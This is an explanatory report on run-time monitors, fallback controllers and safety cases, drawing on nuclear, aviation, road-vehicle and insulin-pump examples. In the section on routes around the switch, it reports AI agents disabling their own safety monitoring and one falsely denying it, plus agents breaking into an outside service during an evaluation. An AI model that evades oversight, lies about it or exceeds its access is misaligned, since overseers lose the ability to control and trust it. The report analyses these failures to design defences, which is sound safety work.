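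The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a monitor that compared each prediction with the patient's later bills would have detected no problem. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health, which the software did not predict.

Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating formal proof on properties whose correctness engineers can specify and check independently. This is sensible, but it leaves harms like this one to measurement, which takes more patients than an overall accuracy test. Suppose the X-ray model misses 5 per cent of disease in most patients and 20 per cent in a group that makes up a twentieth of them. Its overall miss rate is 5.75 per cent, which looks acceptable. A test on 1,000 patients with the disease would include about 50 from the smaller group, and the estimate for them would have a margin of error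 of about 11 percentage points. To reduce that to three points, the developer needs about 680 patients with the disease from the group. Random recruitment would require nearly 14,000 patients with the disease to include that many, so the developer has to recruit from the group specifically.

A hospital could monitor groups instead of individuals. Each month it would compare the model's results with later diagnoses, and if the model did badly for one group, doctors would read those patients' X-rays instead. This switch is useful, but it works only after some patients have been harmed. Of the first 50 patients with the disease in the smaller group, the model would miss about ten, and the hospital might not learn of those misses for months. The doctors also need to be more accurate than the model for that group, which the hospital should measure rather than assume.

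The evidence for release is therefore an error rate for each group that will use the system, measured against the outcome that matters to the patient. If the developer has no such evidence for a group, perhaps children, the stated use can exclude that group. This still does not cover groups that nobody thought to compare or harms that nobody has agreed how to measure.

### One cause that disables primary, monitor and fallback

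Hard situations can make a primary and a monitor fail together even when they share no parts. In a *common-cause failure*, one event or defect, such as a loss of power or an error in shared software, directly disables several components at once.

Nuclear engineers have long worried about this, especially since they began replacing analog controls with digital ones. Analog circuits typically had their own wiring and did one job each, while digital functions often share processors, software and data links. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2026, compiles several decades of records from these systems.

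The records of common-cause failures are mixed. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory found 97 digital failures in US plant reports from 2005 to 2016 and classed 18 of them as potential or confirmed common-cause failures. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, examined 322 events from 1987 to 2006. Of the 49 in safety systems, 27 involved a defect in more than one redundant channel, but none of these defects disabled a whole safety system. The other 273 events were in systems without a safety role. Of these, 77 involved common defects, some of which caused serious operational problems. EPRI concluded that strict independence and simple design had protected the safety systems.

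That conclusion is plausible, though zero cases in 49 events is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. The databases also record only failures, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate per demand.

Individual cases show where a shared part can be overlooked. In one plant, a communication hub failed and the turbine shut down because the backup processor needed that hub to take control. Elsewhere, engineers discovered years after installation that relays controlling emergency diesel generators contained embedded software, a possible common cause of failure that their analysis had left out. EPRI also found a flaw in an automatic self-test that could have blocked the signal for emergency cooling under certain conditions, although operators could have started the cooling by hand.

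Engineers often describe the overlap with a *beta factor*, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its partner. If each of two components fails with probability p when needed, then

probability that both fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If two components each fail once in 1,000 demands (p) and share no causes of failure, both fail together once in a million demands. If 5% of each component's failures come from shared causes (β = 0.05), they fail together about once in 20,000 demands, or 50 times as often. If all failures come from shared causes (β = 1), the second component adds no protection.

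The NRC report cites a Norwegian handbook that suggests a β of 0.03 for hardwired safety systems, 0.05 for programmable ones and 0.07 for standard industrial controllers, based partly on expert judgment. For identical copies of the same software, analysts often assume a β of 1. The choice of β can largely determine the result. In one study of the system that triggers emergency cooling, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the estimated probability that the system would be unavailable from 1.7 to 19 in a million.

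The delivery vehicle's network and monitor might share a camera, a map, a clock and a battery. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, failures of these parts belong to the term for shared causes, which improving the monitor does not change. The overlap can be less visible in monitors for language models. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that a second model reviewing the first often comes from the same line of training and has the same blind spots.

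The standard defence is to separate the main system from its fallback and give each different sensors, power supplies and methods. The fallback can also be the state the system enters when everything else fails. For example, spring-loaded brakes that need power to stay open will close when the power fails, without a signal from any computer. This protects well against power loss, provided it is safe to stop there. It does not protect against a mistake in the shared specification, or against fog that blinds a camera and a laser sensor at the same time.

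Grosvenor and colleagues cite the nuclear records to argue that software faults shared by identical copies are the main concern. But EPRI found that hardware failures, human errors and poor procedures caused more of the events in safety systems than software design did, which suggests a broader search. A developer should therefore identify everything that the primary, monitor, switch and fallback share, including maintenance procedures, then disable or corrupt each shared item in turn to see whether the system still reaches a safe state.

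### Routes around the switch

The guarantee that Wan and colleagues proved for any primary depends on the no-bypass condition, which requires every action that could cause the hazard to pass through the switch. An agent that can change the software around it must also be unable to weaken the monitor, alter its settings or falsify the information it receives. Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company builds a system on this principle, identify an independent check on every consequential action as a common requirement in guidance and research for nuclear power, aviation and space.

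Some gaps in monitoring are deliberate. The monitor in OpenAI's guide does not cover requests through Chat Completions, one of the company's programming interfaces, although other safety checks still apply. For some requests through another interface, it can send an alert but cannot automatically stop the conversation. Such gaps can greatly lower coverage. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions on the interfaces it covers, but a third of all dangerous actions take place elsewhere, it catches 60 per cent overall.

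An agent with broad permissions may also weaken its own monitoring while it works. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in October in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine tasks. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

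An agent disabling its monitor has a large effect on a risk estimate. After an ordinary miss, the monitor can still check the next action, but a disabled monitor misses everything until somebody notices. Suppose an agent disables its monitor on average once in 1,000 tasks. If staff take five tasks to notice, the agent works without a monitor about 0.5 per cent of the time. If they take 500, it does so about a third of the time. Tests of recall with a working monitor don't measure how often the agent will work without one.

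Engineers can address much of this by putting the monitor where the agent has no permission to change it, on a separate computer with separate credentials. They can also make the switch block every action that lacks a fresh approval from the monitor, so that disabling the monitor stops the agent's work. This is much stronger than instructing the agent to leave the monitor alone, because it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the instruction.

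Keeping the monitor out of an agent's reach is hard when the agent maintains the company's own software, since that may include the monitor. A switch also does not cover access that an agent might gain through an unknown flaw or an exception someone grants for convenience.

Developers should compare the monitor's approvals with an independent record of changes. If the database logged 10,000 changes and the monitor approved 9,940, then 60 changes bypassed the monitor, and the developer has to find out how before release. Testers should also try to get actions past the switch, and confirm that work stops when they turn the monitor off. ABC News reports that OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Those tests will help assess the primary controller, but a clean result covers only the situations tested, whereas denying the controller a permission restricts it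 in every situation.

### Harm outside the monitored service

Even if nobody can bypass the switch on a developer's public service, the same model may be running elsewhere without one. This usually happens first within the company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an internal evaluation.

That problem extended beyond one test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath, as quoted by thezvi, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Altman also said OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to alignment and to new monitoring systems.

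The best way to address internal use is to extend both the monitor and the switch to the developer's own work, as OpenAI did for Astra. The developer also needs a safety case before staff first connect the model to tools, networks or company code, because one completed just before public release comes too late to cover that use. The safety case has to cover training and evaluation too.

Monitoring is much less help once someone else has the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the monitor, which is separate software. They can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests. In 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights publicly. Other developers publish weights deliberately. The image generator Stable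 Diffusion came out in 2022 with a filter for sexual images, but people who ran it on their own computers could remove the filter.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. When the US government learned of a bypass in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could suspend the model and restore it with a new classifier. A developer that has published weights can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

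A developer can guard against theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. If the servers can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights takes at least 100 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit is useful only if it applies to every connection out of the building and nobody can carry out a disk.

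Developers who publish weights can argue that outsiders benefit from inspecting and adapting a model, and that publication adds little risk if equally capable weights are already public. The second argument resembles Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, and it can be a good one. But the comparison has to be between models without safeguards, because users can remove any safeguards from a published model. The developer should have skilled testers retrain the model to comply with dangerous requests and then measure what it can do. If the result is unacceptable, adding a monitor cannot make publication safe.

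The same test matters for a model that the developer intends to keep private, because it shows what a thief would gain. The switch offers no protection against the hazard from copies already outside the developer's control.

| Hazard | Why the switch fails | Strongest reply | What remains uncovered | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm complete before anyone can intervene | The flag comes after the action | Delay irreversible actions or require approval | Disclosed secrets; urgent actions; actions nobody recognized as irreversible | A list of irreversible actions within reach; a timed restore from protected copies |
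| Harm that builds up | Every step is acceptable alone | Monitor the whole journey or account | Harm spread over several accounts or companies; totals nobody limited | Full-length tests, including sequences in which every step passes |
| Harm that no rule describes | Each harmful output looks normal | Compare results between groups over time | Early victims; groups nobody compares; harms without an agreed measure | Error rates for each group, measured against real outcomes |
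| One common cause | Primary, monitor and fallback fail together | Separate, diverse parts and a safe state that needs no power | Shared mistakes in the specification; conditions that affect every sensor | A record of everything shared; tests that disable each item in turn |
| Routes around the switch | The action never meets a working monitor | Keep the monitor out of the primary's reach and block unapproved actions | Agents that maintain the monitor; unknown flaws; exceptions that people grant | A match between logged and approved actions; attempts to bypass the switch |
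| Harm outside the monitored service | The model runs where there is no switch, or where users can remove it | Monitor internal use, secure the weights, and publish only models that are acceptable without safeguards | Copies outside the developer's control | A safety case before internal use; tests of the model without safeguards and after hostile retraining |

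## What the safety case must show before release

Other measures have to cover the hazards that a switch cannot. In a safety case, the developer names a measure for each hazard. The measure may be the switch, a speed limit, a maintenance rule or a person with the authority to stop the work. The developer then has to explain what each measure assumes and why it should be expected to work.

### The structure of the argument

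Engineers usually lay out a safety case as a tree. The top claim is that the system is safe enough for its stated use. They divide this into narrower and narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, call an argument *valid* if its premises would justify the conclusion, and *sound* if the premises are also true. Suppose the delivery vehicle's engineers argue that it needs 27 metres to stop and will therefore stop before an obstacle 30 metres away. This argument is valid, but it is unsound on ice because the vehicle needs more than 27 metres to stop there.

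The vehicle's list of hazards might begin with hitting a stationary obstacle. Engineers can assign this hazard to the switch and claim that the vehicle will always stop in time from speeds up to 15 metres per second. The claim assumes that the brakes slow the vehicle at 5 m/s² and engage within 0.3 seconds, that the network cannot accelerate it at more than 3 m/s², and that the detector reports every obstacle at least 32.5 metres away. The evidence would be the induction proof, brake tests, measured delays and the detector's record. The detector is probably a neural network, so its record will be the weakest evidence and will limit how certain the claim can be.

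The list of hazards should also include rear-end collisions, which the switch to the fallback controller can help cause, because a false alarm makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily. The safety case therefore needs another measure for this hazard, such as a limit on the false-alarm rate. A closed street requires an up-to-date map, and worn brakes require inspections. The six kinds of hazard that a switch cannot cover are a reasonable checklist for finding such hazards, though no checklist can prove that the list is complete.

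Engineers should also write down what would defeat each claim. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) do this for a vehicle's object detector in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. One claim in their example is that the test vehicle represents the vehicles on the road. If the company later fits a different camera, the old test results are still correct but no longer describe the vehicles it operates, so the company has to monitor change reports from the workshop. Going through every claim in the argument this way takes work, but the resulting list of things to monitor is based on the argument instead of on whatever data the vehicle happens to record.

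### What the aviation standard accepts

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269, 2021) is an aviation standard for run-time assurance, aimed mainly at uncrewed aircraft. It allows developers to use run-time assurance instead of design-time assurance, or together with it. Design-time assurance means showing, before the aircraft flies, that each component meets its requirements, as software must under DO-178C. An aircraft can therefore carry a neural network that could not pass DO-178C.

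This exemption applies only to the primary. The monitor, the switch, the fallback and the component that checks incoming data must all reach the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets. For aircraft, these levels run from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure would not affect safety. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision of the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that if the primary's job would normally call for level A, the parts that constrain it need level A too. The developer saves effort only if those parts are simple enough to reach that level with less work than the primary would need.

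The standard also says where the aircraft may use the arrangement:

covered conditions = (conditions in which some fallback works) ∩ (conditions in which some monitor works)

The symbol ∩ means that both must hold. "Coverage" here is a region of operating conditions, not the share of dangerous situations that end safely. If engineers have proved that the delivery vehicle's brakes work on dry roads and that its monitor works in daylight, the covered conditions are dry roads in daylight. At dusk, the company must either use another monitor proved to work in that light or keep the vehicle indoors. ASTM requires the designer to use the system only inside the covered region.

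Before release, engineers have to show that the monitor detects misbehavior throughout the region it is meant to cover. They can do this for altitude or distance from a boundary, because instruments measure those quantities directly. The requirement is demanding for systems that rely on cameras, because nobody can yet define a comparable region for a monitor that has to tell a child from a plastic bag.

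The standard requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and to detect failures of the monitor and fallback themselves. But it only recommends that they set an acceptable false-alarm rate and avoid using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed primary controller. A company could apparently meet the standard even if its primary controller were poor and the monitor constantly interrupted it. A regulator deciding on release would do well to treat both recommendations as requirements.

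ASTM lists faster updates as a benefit because a developer can change the primary controller after certification with little change to the approval. This is reasonable where the approval depends on a proven bound, but not where it depends on a measured accident rate or false-alarm rate.

### The US military's criteria

Some criteria in the US military's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, are written for controllers that engineers can verify directly. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined whether an aircraft with a neural-network controller could satisfy those criteria. Their design used a command filter instead of a switch.

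Under the handbook's usual reasoning, an aircraft is safe if its controller and vehicle have both been verified. With a filter, engineers verify fewer properties of the controller and vehicle but add a proof about the filter. Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed sections 14 and 15, on system safety and software, and found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet by the handbook's own methods.

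Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify every function, and the team saw no limitation in meeting it with an argument about the filter. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards. An argument about the filter only partly satisfies this criterion, because it covers just the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. For example, a filter that keeps an aircraft away from other traffic does not stop the network from wasting fuel unless engineers add a constraint on fuel.

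The argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, many of them mathematical analyses or checks on simulations. To show that engineers have defined the safe region correctly, the developer needs an official's approval of the safety constraint, a comparison of the vehicle model with a more detailed simulation, limits on disturbances such as wind, and known delays. The developer also has to show how the vehicle responds in extreme cases. Most of this evidence concerns the filter and the vehicle, so much of it should remain valid if the developer retrains the network.

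The study describes a possible route to approval, but no aircraft has been approved that way. The design was abstract, and the team did not have time to analyse sections 4 and 6, which concern systems and control behavior. Those sections may well contain criteria that are harder to meet for a network that flies an aircraft.

### European guidance

European regulators give the fallback a narrower role. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for AI systems that assist people or work with them. It describes a monitor that disables a faulty network and hands over to "a traditional backup system". A developer may use this to compensate for incomplete evidence about how the network learned or why it produces its outputs, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. The developer can therefore argue that the backup limits the harm from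 a network they cannot fully explain, but they must still analyse the hazards.

The backup must also go through the safety assessment, and EASA may require it to be independent of the network. EASA said it would at first reject machine learning in the most critical components, which for aircraft are those at assurance levels A and B. Under F3269, an unassured network can perform a level A function if level A components bound its behavior. EASA's guidance appears to rule this out for now, because it also forbids developers to lower the assurance level of anything inside the AI component. EASA cites limited experience as one reason and says it will revisit the restriction.

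In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the person in charge may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, describes an independent "operational oversight system" that could replace a human supervisor. According to the post, EASA might also lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. Evidence that a switch reduces risk could then count directly towards certification.

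AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes a formal rule proposal, opened in November 2025, which is the first of two stages. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation. EASA already applies its guidance to individual projects through *special conditions*, requirements written for designs that the existing rules did not anticipate.

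*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA offers little guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the network. Developers therefore have to work out much of the method themselves. For the delivery vehicle, they would have to translate "dry roads in daylight" into a description of brightness, glare and road surfaces that engineers can compare with the training images.

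### Road vehicles

Many developers of driverless vehicles follow UL 4600, a standard from 2020 that lists what a safety case should consider without prescribing a design. Wagner and Carlan, whose company advises such developers, accept that a new vehicle cannot have driven far enough beforehand to prove its accident rate. They would instead base the release decision on testing, careful engineering, the developer's safety culture and feedback after release.

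That is realistic, but it depends heavily on the company acting on the feedback. Wagner and Carlan therefore reject the argument that a developer can launch with low standards and fix the faults later with updates. They also attach a *safety performance indicator* to each claim, a measurement that would show if the claim were false. Rising rates of sensor faults or missed objects can give an earlier warning than crashes.

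### An insulin pump, worked through

Insulin pumps illustrate what a safety case has to do when the fallback cannot undo the harm. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and many wear a pump that delivers it under the skin. Too much insulin can cause severely low blood glucose, which can lead to a seizure or loss of consciousness. Too little for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

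Suppose the primary controller is a neural network that reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and sets the insulin dose. The monitor checks the sensor, the radio link and the network's output. The fallback is a constant dose rate that the person's doctor has chosen.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes this kind of software as an "interoperable automated glycemic controller". The conditions that such a device must meet, called *special controls*, cover much of what a safety case would. The manufacturer must trace every hazard to a measure that controls it, and show that each measure works in the final design. It must specify which sensors and pumps may connect to the controller, and show that treatment remains safe when a connection drops and when it returns. The FDA also requires clinical data that represent the intended users, a study of whether they can operate the device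 safely, and a log of commands, alarms and faults. It can order further data collection after release to look for rare harms.

The preset rate is a good fallback if the sensor stops working, since many people have used a pump at preset rates for years. It helps much less if the network has already delivered too much. Suppose a person's glucose is 120 mg/dL, and the preset rate would keep it there between meals. Each extra unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL over about four hours. A faulty sensor reads 250, and the network aims for 110, so it delivers

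(250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 extra units

The 2.8 units of extra insulin are enough to lower this person's glucose by 140 mg/dL, which is more than the 120 they have. They will become dangerously ill unless they eat sugar in time. If the monitor flags the sensor ten minutes later, the pump returns to the preset rate, but the 2.8 units already delivered keep working for hours. Stopping the pump completely would help a little, but too late, because injected insulin acts slowly.

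The safety case therefore needs a dose limit that is applied before delivery. To keep this person's glucose from falling below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for a low, the pump can allow at most (120 − 70) / 50 = 1 extra unit in any four hours. A few lines of code in the pump can enforce this limit whatever dose the network requests, and engineers can inspect that code or even prove it correct.

But the right limit depends on the person's true glucose, which the pump can only estimate from the sensor. If true glucose is 80 when the sensor reads 250, one extra unit brings it down to 30, a severe low. A limit of 0.2 units would be safe in that case, but it would make the automation nearly useless. Even with the one-unit limit, a person whose glucose really is 250 would get down only to 200 in four hours. No fixed limit removes the hazard and still lets the network control glucose effectively.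 The rest of the claim has to depend on how rarely the sensor is badly wrong, and on trials of the complete system.

### What a trial can and cannot show

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports one such trial of Control-IQ, an automated system that uses a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. The 112 people who used it increased their time in the target glucose range from 61 to 71 per cent. The 56 people who used a pump and sensor without this automation stayed at 59 per cent. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

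This is strong evidence of benefit, but the automated group accumulated only about 56 person-years of use, which is too little to tell us much about rare harm. With no severe lows in that time, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/56, or 5.4 per 100 person-years. At that rate, 10,000 users would have more than 500 severe lows a year. To show a rate below 1 per 100 person-years, a manufacturer would need about 300 person-years without a severe low, for example 600 people using the system for six months.

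Another trial shows how uncertain such comparisons can be. In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), Russell, Beck and colleagues followed 326 people for 13 weeks. Severe low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 events per 100 person-years with the automated system and 10.8 with standard care. That is roughly ten events among 219 people and three among 107, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out that the system raised the risk.

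Neither trial measured the fallback separately. In the trial by Brown and colleagues, the system was in automated mode for a median of 90 per cent of the time, so most of the evidence is about the primary controller. A manufacturer should record every takeover by the fallback and the person's glucose over the following hours.

One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis after the failure of the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body. Switching to the preset dose could not have helped, because that dose would have gone through the same tube.

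| Claim | What supports it | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment stays safe when the sensor or radio link fails | The switch to the preset rate | Tests that cut and restore each connection | The preset rate may be out of date, or wrong during illness or exercise |
| A false high reading cannot cause a large overdose | A dose limit in the pump | Inspection or proof of the limiting code; the sensor's accuracy study | One extra unit is too much if true glucose is already near 80 |
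| Severe lows are rare in months of ordinary use | Trials of the complete system | About 300 person-years without one, for a claim of fewer than 1 per 100 | Rarer harms; people who differ from the volunteers |
| Users notice when insulin is not reaching the body | Alarms and training | Bench tests of blockages; a study with real users | Slow leaks that raise no alarm; people who are asleep |
| The pump does not stop without warning | Battery alarms and a spare supply of insulin | Battery tests with every connected device | New phones and apps that nobody has tested |

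The dose limit and the trials support most of the claim about overdoses. A manufacturer using a new neural network would have to run its own trial, because the published results are for other controllers. The sensor's accuracy study may still apply if the new system uses the same sensor in similar people.

### Limits on use

Gaps in a safety case can become conditions of release. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, suggests asking applicants early what their system should not be used for. The FDA's special controls require a warning against use in children except where evidence shows that such use is safe. When the agency first authorized Control-IQ in December 2019, it limited the system to people aged 14 and over, the ages studied in its trial. It lowered the limit to six in June 2020, after a trial in 101 children aged 6 to 13.

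A condition like this lets most users benefit while evidence for the others is still being gathered. It works only if people follow it, and a label can't stop a parent from giving a pump to a younger child. The delivery vehicle's developer can do better by programming the software not to start outside the approved streets and weather.

### Monitoring the case's own assumptions

Some assumptions can become false while the system is running. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, describes an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Engineers had verified a model of the vehicle, but only on the assumptions that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that its sonar readings are accurate within set limits. A strong current or murky water could make either assumption false.

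The paper proposes a monitor for each assumption, which estimates the probability that the assumption still holds. Which assumptions matter depends on the situation. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, missed obstacles matter but false detections do not. The paper's formula reverses these two, which shows that someone should check the logic of a safety case too. If four assumptions matter and each holds with 99 per cent probability, all four hold with at least 96 per cent probability, however they depend on each other. The paper reports no test of the combined monitor.

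A failed assumption often requires a different response from an ordinary takeover. If the delivery vehicle detects ice, for example, it has to slow down at once or use the longer boundary. Zheng and colleagues propose that each component report an "unknown" or degraded status when its assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system can respond.

Other assumptions are about the fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest checking whether any vehicle is running unapproved software, whether any camera has gone more than six months without calibration, and whether the fleet misses pedestrians at least 10 per cent more often than in tests. If so, the company has to show that the case still holds or take action, such as lowering speed, shrinking the operating area or grounding the fleet.

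The checks on software and calibration are easy to apply, but the check on missed pedestrians needs a lot of data. If the test rate was two misses per 1,000 miles, chance alone would push the count past the trigger in about a third of all 1,000-mile periods. To reliably distinguish a real 10 per cent rise from chance, the company would need around 900 misses, or about 450,000 miles of driving at that rate. It also needs a second way to find pedestrians that the detector missed, such as a laser sensor or people who review the recordings.

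### Retesting after updates

An update can make a monitored system less safe even if it improves the primary, as the driving simulations showed. The release conditions should therefore state which tests the developer must repeat after each kind of change. Wagner and Carlan recommend linking every claim to the current version of its evidence, so that software can identify which claims a change affects. For the insulin pump, a new network would require a new estimate of severe lows, but the proof of the dose limit would still hold if the pump's code were unchanged.

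The list has to include changes outside the primary controller. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care, which makes the pump used with Control-IQ, recalled a version of its iPhone app that could repeatedly crash and restart. The restarts caused extra radio traffic, which drained the pump's battery, and a pump with an empty battery can't deliver either the automated dose or the preset one. The FDA's recall notice reported 224 injuries and no deaths. Tests of the dosing algorithm would not have revealed this fault, because it was in the app.

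### Thresholds for withdrawal

Before release, the developer and the regulator should agree on which results would end the deployment. After an accident, a company has strong reasons to treat the event as exceptional, and a numerical threshold set in advance is harder to dispute.

Suppose the regulator accepts the insulin pump on the claim that severe lows occur at most twice per 100 person-years. With 1,000 users, that allows 20 severe lows in the first year. If the threshold for withdrawal is 30, a pump that just meets the claim would reach it only about 2 per cent of the time, and a pump with twice the claimed rate would reach it about 95 per cent of the time. The manufacturer also needs a way to learn of severe lows, since someone who recovers at home may not report one. If it hears of only half of them, a pump with twice the claimed rate will appear to just meet the claim.

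A single event can also justify withdrawal if it disproves a claim that should always hold. If the log shows that a pump delivered two extra units when its limit was one, the proof that it stays within that limit, or one of the proof's assumptions, is wrong, and every pump with the same code may have the fault.

Withdrawing the automated mode can also do harm. Users would probably lose some of the extra time in the target range that it had given them, so the threshold should reflect how well they would do without it. The manufacturer may be able to restore an earlier version instead. If it cannot, every user will depend on the preset rate at the same time, as hundreds of robotaxis needed help at once in the San Francisco power failure. The conditions of release should therefore require doctors to review the preset rates regularly, including for people whose pumps have hardly ever used them.
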